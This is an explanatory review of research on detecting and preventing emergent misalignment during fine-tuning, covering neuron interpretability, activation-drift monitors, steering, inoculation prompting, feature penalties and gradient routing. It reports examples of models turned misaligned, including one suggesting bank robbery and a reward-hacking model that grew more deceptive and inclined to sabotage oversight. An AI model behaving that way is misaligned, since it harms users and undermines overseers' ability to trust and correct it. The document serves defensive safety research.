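A direction combines the activations of many neurons into one reading. The program multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 5, and the direction's numbers for them are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. If fine-tuning raises the first two activations by 0.5 each, the reading rises to 2.7. Researchers usually find a direction by comparing activations on examples with and without a trait, so they have to know in advance which trait to watch.

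A sparse autoencoder can be used without specifying the trait in advance. It is a second network that learns to break activations into features, each with its own direction. Only a few features are active at once. But someone has to train the second network and then work out what its features mean, and there can be millions of them.

A behaviour may also depend on a small group of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for such groups in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using ten million prompts. One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". When the researchers switched off these six, the model's predictions after "an" changed greatly (a median divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change). When they kept the six, along with four always-on neurons,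 and removed all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053. This is a simple rule of grammar, and a behaviour such as flattery may depend on more neurons.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

For years, most researchers thought that the activation of a single neuron in a language model meant very little, because the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly often had nothing obvious in common. The most famous example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Ryzhenkov and Volkov describe a neuron that might fire on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *DUNE* (2026) reports similar mixtures in a small Gemma model, including a neuron that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

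The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it puts unrelated concepts into the same neuron if they don't interfere with each other. The groupings would then be almost arbitrary, which would be a serious problem for monitoring. If the neuron for flattery also fired on Korean text, its average activation would rise whenever the training data contained more Korean.

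Early measurements seemed to confirm the problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to explain in words what the neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, do. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority.

### The case that most neurons are readable

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. He works at the AI company Goodfire and helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field.

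He first went back to InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated concepts that would be expected if superposition were the explanation. He now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

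His evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can output negative as well as positive numbers, so he counted each neuron's two signs, or poles, separately. About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures had an understandable history. For instance, one neuron that might easily look arbitrary to someone who saw it only after training first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent.

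The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far down the list of weak activations the auditor looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more precise tests on another model. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts to zero for each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron studied. A second model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

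That test is easier than what a monitor would have to do. Text that activates a Colorado neuron is easy to tell apart from random text, because most text has nothing to do with Colorado. A monitor for bad medical advice would have to distinguish it from good medical advice. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Part of the earlier confusion may have come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about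 1% of the time or less.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) is the most relevant part of its series for monitoring. It selects neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Single neurons therefore look useful when nobody has labelled data yet or an engineer doesn't know what to look for, but a trained detector is still the better choice for a known trait with plenty of examples.

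### How far readable neurons help

*Media Monitor* also reports replies from several researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall outlook.

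Potts's first complaint is somewhat weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published their measurements. Hilton's is harder to answer, and it is compatible with most of Cammarata's findings. Even a complete list of accurate neuron descriptions would not explain how thousands of neurons work together to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

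The number of neurons a model needs for each token also grows with its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to prevent the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

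A monitor can work without a full explanation of the network, as long as its reading changes when the behaviour does. Someone must also pick the right neurons before the behaviour appears, which is harder. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one original motive for studying the insides of language models was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen yet. Descriptions based on how neurons respond to ordinary text may be a poor guide to such behaviour.

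The choice between neurons and learned features may matter less than it seems. Sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons, according to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), which summarises Cammarata's essay.

### Following neurons from snapshot to snapshot

Researchers had tried to track the meanings of single neurons during training well before this dispute. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) did this for image classifiers. The program runs a set of test images through each snapshot of the network and compares each neuron's responses with a list of concept words. It then places the neuron on a map of word meanings, close to the words that fit it best.

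An engineer can mark any word on the same map as an anchor, including an undesirable one such as a word that stands for a bias, and see which neurons move towards it. The program also measures how well the neurons cover a whole set of anchors:

anchor distance = average, over all anchors, of the distance to the nearest neuron

If there are two anchors and their nearest neurons are 0.3 and 0.5 away, the anchor distance is 0.4. A low value means the network has at least one neuron close to each concept.

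Khan and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 as it learned to recognise places. After the first pass through the data, its neurons responded to lines, patterns and textures, and the word that best fitted one of them was "zigzagged". Neurons that detected objects and scenes appeared later. The neurons spread out over the map early in training and then mostly stayed where they were. Judging by this one run, an unwanted concept might appear early and stay, so an engineer should take frequent snapshots at the start.

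The researchers then repeated the training with a learning rate that was far too high. The anchor distance ended at 0.47, compared with 0.38 in the good run. However, the failed network's accuracy was only 3%, so the problem was obvious without a map of its neurons. A better test would use a network with normal accuracy and one unwanted concept.

### Emergent misalignment

Such a test became possible for language models in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

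Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training data other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and they are also harder to find in a dataset.

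The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a different persona, such as a "bad boy".

A possible explanation is that during pre-training, a model learns to imitate all sorts of people, including malicious ones, from text by and about them. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen any character who would give such advice, because that lowers the loss. That character also has other habits, so the model picks up behaviour that was never in the fine-tuning data.

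### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million learned features. Their search had four steps:

1. They recorded how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.
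4. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the researchers' main set of fine-tuned models.

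The most important result for monitoring is that the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score in the researchers' behavioural test was still zero. The researchers mixed good and bad data in datasets of 6,000 examples, so 5% was 300 bad examples. Misalignment appeared in the test at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

This experiment compared separate models, each after fine-tuning. It shows that the feature is sensitive to small amounts of bad data, but not that the feature would rise before bad behaviour appears within a single run. The reading at 5% could have been either a warning or a false alarm, since the model trained on that mixture did nothing wrong in the test.

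Another experiment suggests that such readings can reveal problems that the main misalignment test misses. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on that test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they knew what behaviour they were looking for, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the persona was likely to be among the largest changes. They also ranked the features using the fine-tuning data alone, without the test questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read through. But they still needed a test for the behaviour to confirm that those features caused it.

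### Monitoring seven traits at every checkpoint

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) followed single runs from start to finish. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) using LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

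They watched directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The method works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, the researchers write five instructions that fit a trait and five that contradict it, such as telling the model that it has no safety constraints. They combine each instruction with the same 30 questions and record the activations in one layer just before the model would begin its answer. This gives 150 recordings for the trait and 150 against it.
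2. They subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the direction for the trait.
3. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the current model and average the activations. The prompts cover many topics but don't mention the traits.
4. They measure how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions since the start. The seven numbers together form the drift vector.
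5. A regressor, a small statistical model, converts the drift vector into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. If the prediction is above 6%, the monitor raises an alarm.

The fourth step is a simple calculation for each trait:

drift = (average activations now − average activations at the start) · direction

Suppose the average activations measure 2.0 along the harmlessness direction at the start and 1.4 after 30 steps, a drift of −0.6. The researchers divide this by the overall size of the original activations, because some models have activations up to 80 times as large as others. If that size is 10, the harmlessness entry in the drift vector is −0.06.

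For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a regressor to estimate misalignment from these numbers. They used training runs on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary school mathematics. They also measured misalignment directly in these runs by having GPT-4o grade the model's answers at each checkpoint.

### How well the monitor worked

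The researchers tested the monitor on three datasets that the regressors had not been trained on. They trained four models three times on each dataset, which gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its graded answers were misaligned, and this applied to 217 of them. The best version of the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

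Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 468 checkpoints are much weaker evidence than 468 separate runs. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate a rate of 0.4 to 3.6% for missed checkpoints and 0.4 to 4.4% for false alarms.

They gave the same task to monitors that used other measurements. The table shows the best result for each, and the results for two regressors for the seven traits.

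| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, with a random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, with a linear regressor | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| A single direction for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along the one axis on which runs differed most | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
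| 256 learned features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The training loss was a poor detector, as one would expect when the training data reward the fault. The single "evil" direction flagged nearly all the unsafe checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones. The learned features did poorly too, but they came from a small autoencoder with 256 features, so the result is weak evidence about how one with 2.1 million would perform.

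The choice of regressor mattered about as much as the choice of traits. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can learn that a fall in harmlessness is worrying only alongside some other change. A linear regressor adds up the seven drifts with fixed weights, and it missed nine times as many dangerous checkpoints as the random forest.

The choice of directions affects how well the monitor works. A monitor using seven directions unrelated to safety, such as formality, humour and warmth, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven random directions missed 43.9%. Tracking only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as tracking all of the original seven traits.

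A more demanding test used questions about extreme sports. For every dangerous answer in the dataset, GPT-4o wrote a harmless answer to the same question, and the researchers fine-tuned each model once on the dangerous answers and once on the harmless ones. Training on harmless answers also shifted the activations a lot. In Llama, the shift was 72% as large as with dangerous answers, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. All the missed checkpoints had true misalignment rates between 6 and 8.4%, just above the threshold. This test is the best evidence that the monitor responds to what a model learns and not simply to how much it changes.

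### Whether the alarm comes early

In the main test, 24 of the 36 runs became dangerous. Among those 24, the alarm came before the behavioural threshold in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, which is negligible when the checkpoints are ten steps apart.

The monitor is therefore mostly a lightweight substitute for a behavioural test, which is how Nghiem and colleagues describe it. It could still give an earlier warning, because a developer without the resources to grade hundreds of answers every ten steps may be able to run 115 prompts that often. The alarm could then come at step 40, for example, even if the next behavioural test weren't due until step 200.

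All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so an engineer who had paused one of those runs to investigate would not have wasted the effort.

### When the monitor needs recalibrating

The results above are for new datasets, but with familiar models and a familiar training method. When the researchers instead trained all of a model's weights, the monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well by how dangerous they were, but the old alarm threshold was no longer suitable. The drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA, but reached its final size within ten steps with full training.

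Changing the model can cause worse failures. Monitors trained on the four smaller models worked well on Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but on a Qwen model of the same size the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. A regressor trained on the Qwen model's own runs missed 16.4%. Recalibration also helped with much longer runs, but it did not solve the problem when a model was already misaligned at the start, perhaps because the method measures change from the starting point and such a model has less room to change.

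Recalibrating the monitor requires training runs that go wrong. The researchers tested how much it depended on different kinds of dangerous data by leaving them out of the calibration. Without the three datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme sports dataset, it missed 68%. A developer who wants such a monitor therefore has to misalign copies of the model on purpose, in several ways, and grade the results. This is practical for a model with 8 billion parameters if many fine-tuning runs will follow, but less so for a single large run.

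Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. They leave open whether the same seven directions would work in reinforcement learning, or with a model that deliberately hides a behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence about a related fault. It describes a clear internal signal when a model cheats to obtain a reward, and small classifiers that detect it from the activations in real time.

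### What an alarm means when faults are rare

Almost half of the checkpoints in the main test were dangerous, because the researchers had chosen datasets that might cause misalignment. Of the monitor's 218 alarms, 213 (98%) were correct. Dangerous checkpoints are probably much rarer in ordinary fine-tuning, and a far larger share of the same monitor's alarms would then be false.

Suppose that only 1% of checkpoints are dangerous. Out of 10,000 checkpoints, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches about 98 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, which makes 198. Of the 296 alarms, only about one in three is correct. In general, if p is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, m the share of those that the monitor misses and f the share of safe ones that set it off,

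share of alarms that are correct = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

| Dangerous checkpoints | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 46% (as in the test) | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

When faults are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. The single "evil" direction catches almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits do, but if 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, only about one in 27 of its alarms would be correct.

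The one-in-three figure may be too pessimistic. None of the false alarms in the main test came from the 12 runs that stayed safe throughout, so healthy runs might set off the monitor less than 2% of the time. With the error rates from the extreme-sports test, about half the alarms would be correct. But 12 runs on a single dataset are too few to establish a low rate, and ordinary training data vary much more than that dataset does.

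Whether one correct alarm in three is good enough depends on the response to each alarm. If the engineer responds with a behavioural test, they run 296 tests instead of 10,000 and still find 98 of the 100 dangerous checkpoints. If the program automatically changes the training instead, about two in three of its corrections will be applied to a model that was still safe.

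## Correcting unwanted behaviour during training

Some alarms will be false, so a correction must do little harm to a healthy model as well as work on a faulty one. The mildest corrections stop training early or slow it down. Others supply the unwanted trait from outside while the model trains, block the directions that carry it, or confine it to a part of the network that developers can delete afterwards. These need more preparation because the engineer has to know what the trait looks like in the data or inside the network.

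### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether models learn a narrow task before they become misaligned. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code, for about 40 steps each. They had checkpoints complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a run as misaligned if the insecure-code model scored significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. This comparison controls for the slight damage that any fine-tuning can do.

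The researchers trained each model twice, with different random seeds. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. For these seven runs, the table shows the last checkpoint without significant misalignment.

| Model | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
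| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

The models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. Stopping DeepSeek-V3.1 after a fifth of its training would have sacrificed little or no learning of the task.

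These figures rely on hindsight, though. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and even the two runs of Qwen3-235B differed by 12 steps, so nobody could have known in advance when to stop. The engineer has to test checkpoints during training or rely on a monitor. A checkpoint without significant misalignment may also be slightly misaligned. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code counterpart.

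All 12 models that the researchers fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. Stopping early could not prevent this in any of them without giving up more than a tenth of the task. This is probably because many of the test sentences concern harm to people, which is close to what the models learn from the medical data. Stopping early can prevent a fault without giving up much of the task only if the model learns them at different times.

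Some companies let customers fine-tune a model but don't give them its checkpoints. For such cases, Schreiber and Goldstein tried fine-tuning GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one lower rate, so a better setting may exist.

### Supplying the trait from outside

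Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), pushes a model towards the unwanted trait while it trains. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied the method in detail, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an "evil" trait. It has three steps:

1. Before training, the engineer finds a direction v for the trait, in much the same way as Nghiem and colleagues did for their seven traits.
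2. During fine-tuning, the program adds this direction to the activations h of one layer, with a strength ε:

   new h = h + εv

3. When training ends, the engineer removes the added direction.

Suppose a model needs a reading of 5 along the "evil" direction to predict malicious answers well, but its current reading is 1. Ordinary training changes the weights to add the missing 4. If steering adds the 4 instead, training does not need to change the weights to raise the reading, which returns to 1 when the steering is removed. If steering adds 6, the total of 7 is too high, and training pushes the model's own reading down towards −1.

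Measurements by Grant and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. At the start of ordinary training on malicious answers, the gradient pushed the activations towards evil, but steering at a strength of 2 made it push them away. After training, the steered model's own reading was 7.0 below the original model's, whereas ordinary training had raised it by 5.7. Steering in a random direction of the same size left 98% of the evil behaviour in place, so a disturbance alone isn't enough to prevent it.

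Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. The engineer adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training and leaves it out afterwards. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods at strengths that weakened a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, by about the same amount. For inoculation prompting, they picked one of three instructions at random for each example. A language model scored how evil the answers were from 0 to 100.

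| | No protection | Steering | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training on mildly evil answers | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score after training on strongly evil answers | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Effect on a model that was already strongly evil, compared with further ordinary training | – | −61.0 | −0.7 |
| Use of capitals after training on answers in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

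The third row matters most for repairs made mid-run, because the model may already have the trait by the time a monitor raises an alarm. In this test, only steering removed much of the trait. A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better than a random choice of three, but still had far less effect than steering.

As the last row shows, the main side effect is that both methods roughly halved a harmless habit the model learned from the same data. At a strength of 3 or more, steering blocked nearly all of the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. If a developer's data teach a useful skill and a bad trait in the same answers, the model could learn less of the skill.

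Steering also works better on some models and traits than on others. On Llama-3.1-8B, it left an evil score of 55.8, while prompts reduced the score to 0.9. It lowered the score for hallucination (making things up) only from 99.3 to 86.0. An engineer can partly predict how well steering will work by measuring, before training, whether the added direction reverses the gradient along the unwanted trait. This check correctly predicted that the "evil" direction would also protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy direction wouldn't protect against evil, but it missed the failure on hallucination.

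Engineers can also steer a model after training, but then they have to do it every time the model runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering towards honesty reduced misaligned answers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one technique and 20.8% with another. The models, traits and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with the results above.

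### When a prompt can't do the job

Inoculation prompting works only if the model can already show the trait on request. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on French text written in a cipher, and wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. No instruction could make the original model write in the cipher, and inoculation prompting failed to keep the model from learning it.

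An alternative is to first train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to show only the unwanted trait. The developer freezes this adapter and keeps it attached while a second adapter learns the task. The developer then removes the first adapter. Trained this way, the model learned to speak French without reliably picking up the cipher. Training the first adapter doesn't require examples that resemble the task data, so a developer could reuse it for many runs.

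Another weakness of inoculation prompting is that a model may pass ordinary tests and still become misaligned when a prompt resembles its training context, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The paper reports the same problem when developers mixed harmless data into the bad data, or fine-tuned the model on good answers afterwards. In experiments by Riché and colleagues, even instructions that told the model *not* to be malicious could bring the trait back after inoculation prompting. The basic adapter left no new triggers of this kind in three tests. A later automated search for harmful prompts didn't find any either, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

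Across nine tests with different models and traits, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly, but the model kept less of the desired trait than with prompts or steering. A second version, which learns when to switch the unwanted adapter on, kept about as much of the desired trait as steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly. It left slightly more triggers than the basic version. The uncertainties are wide, so these averages are a poor basis for choosing a method for a particular model.

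### Explaining a concept away

Why should a model fail to learn something that its training data plainly show? Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, offer a general answer, which covers prompts and steering as well as several other methods. They start from a standard result about training with rewards. If training maximises the reward r but also penalises departures from the original model, the best possible model gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

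π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, and β sets how strong the penalty is. A reward usually mixes several concepts, such as helpfulness, honesty and, by accident, flattery. If cᵢ measures how clearly an answer shows concept i, and the concepts are independent of each other, the formula becomes a sum:

log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + a constant for each prompt

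Each concept now has its own term. Suppose that the original model is equally likely to give a flattering answer and a plain one, that the two score 0.8 and 0.2 for flattery, and that β is 1. The flattery term then makes the flattering answer four times as likely as the plain one. If a temporary prompt or direction already makes it four times as likely, the weights don't have to change to account for the flattery in the data, and the model's preference for flattery should disappear when the engineer removes the prompt or direction.

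A developer can also subtract the concept directly from the reward, using a score s for how strongly an answer shows it and a weight λ:

new r = r − λs

Another option is to filter out the examples, or just the words, that carry the concept. Bhalla and colleagues also count concept ablation and gradient routing, described below, as forms of explaining away.

The researchers tested the idea by planting five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: a habit of bringing up goblins, cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote 5% of the fine-tuning answers to show it. They also replaced 5% of the preference pairs, which train a model to prefer one answer over another, with pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the other was neutral. In the goblin experiment, the model brought up goblins in half of its answers to one set of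 prompts.

The researchers then repeated the preference training with four remedies: prompts, steering, a corrected reward and the removal of single words or word pieces. All four could substantially reduce the planted traits. Removing words worked less well for broad traits such as formality, which don't depend on particular words.

The planted traits were easier to correct because the researchers knew exactly what they had added and could build a clean direction for each. Problems found in a real dataset were harder. When the researchers tried to suppress one kind of formatting, such as bold type, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emoji. They also tried to stop four more specific behaviours, including flattery of users who asked about physics. The best method reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for made-up web links. The formula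 assumes that concepts are independent, but flattery of users who ask about physics is closely related to flattery in general.

If a temporary addition explains the trait, the malicious answers should become easier to predict, so the loss on them should fall. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts did lower this loss, from 3.70 to 3.36, but steering at a strength of 2 raised it to 3.97. A random direction raised it about as much, yet only steering towards evil gave protection. That protection kept improving at higher strengths, with the evil score falling to 2.8 at a strength of 9. Explaining away therefore accounts well for prompts and weak steering, but much of the protection from strong steering seems to come from the pushback in the earlier example, where steering supplied 6 and the data required only 4.

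### Removing or blocking a direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach to steering and removes the unwanted direction during training. If v has a length of 1, the program replaces the activations h with

new h = h − (h · v)v

In the earlier example of a direction, the activations were 2, 1 and 5, the direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the reading was 2. The program subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the activations, which leaves 0.8, −0.6 and 5 and makes the reading zero. No change to the weights can lower the loss by using this direction, so the model has to learn the task in some other way. The engineer stops the subtraction after training.

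Schreiber and Goldstein report that Helena Casademunt and colleagues, who introduced concept ablation in 2025, used it to reduce emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models. They also point out that a person has to interpret the learned features separately for each model. In the nine tests by Riché and colleagues, concept ablation on average balanced the two traits less well than the best of the other methods.

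BLOCK-EM leaves the unwanted features in place but makes it costly to strengthen them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. With a search much like the one that Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona, they picked 20 learned features that could both cause and cure the misalignment. During later training runs, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text, and the program adds a penalty to the loss:

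penalty = Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

Here z is a feature's current activation and z₀ is its activation in the frozen copy. (For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the program uses z₀ − z instead.) If a feature's activation is 2 in the frozen copy, a rise to 2.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 and a rise to 4 gives a penalty of 4. A fall to 1.5 gives no penalty, because that is the safe direction.

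Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. With λ at 1,000, misalignment fell to 21%, with almost no loss of coherence. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty worked much better. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its normal level.

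Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. Across six fields, a moderately strong penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14%. Penalising random features had little or no effect, so the reduction depended on which features were chosen.

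These results are for a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even with a strong penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model while the model wrote its answers, so it must have passed through that layer in some form that the 20 features didn't capture. A new search found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. In a long training run, an engineer would therefore have to repeat the search from time to time, and a monitor that tracked only the blocked features could miss the fault completely.

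BLOCK-EM balanced safety and task performance better than inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering after training and a general penalty on departing from the original model. But the task here was to give bad advice. Riché and colleagues object that such tests favour any method that stops a model from generalising, whether the generalisation is good or bad. Developers usually want a useful skill to carry over to new situations. The same objection applies to early stopping, since the skill the models had 93% learned was writing insecure code.

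### Confining a behaviour to a part that can be deleted

With gradient routing, the model is free to learn the unwanted behaviour, but only in a part of the network that developers have set aside for it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, change backpropagation so that different examples update different parts. For a unit v that feeds into later units u, the gradient becomes

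routed gradient at v = Σ α × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The developer chooses α for each example and each connection. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If α is 0, that example can't change the weights behind that connection. The network still computes its outputs in the usual way.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", they let the gradient through only one of the numbers that the model passes between its middle layers. That number also came to stand for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted the gradient for those words. They call this absorption. Once the chosen part has learned something useful for related examples, it helps to predict them too, so the rest of the network is under less pressure to learn the same thing. This is the same logic as explaining away, except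 that part of the network now does what the prompt or steering direction did.

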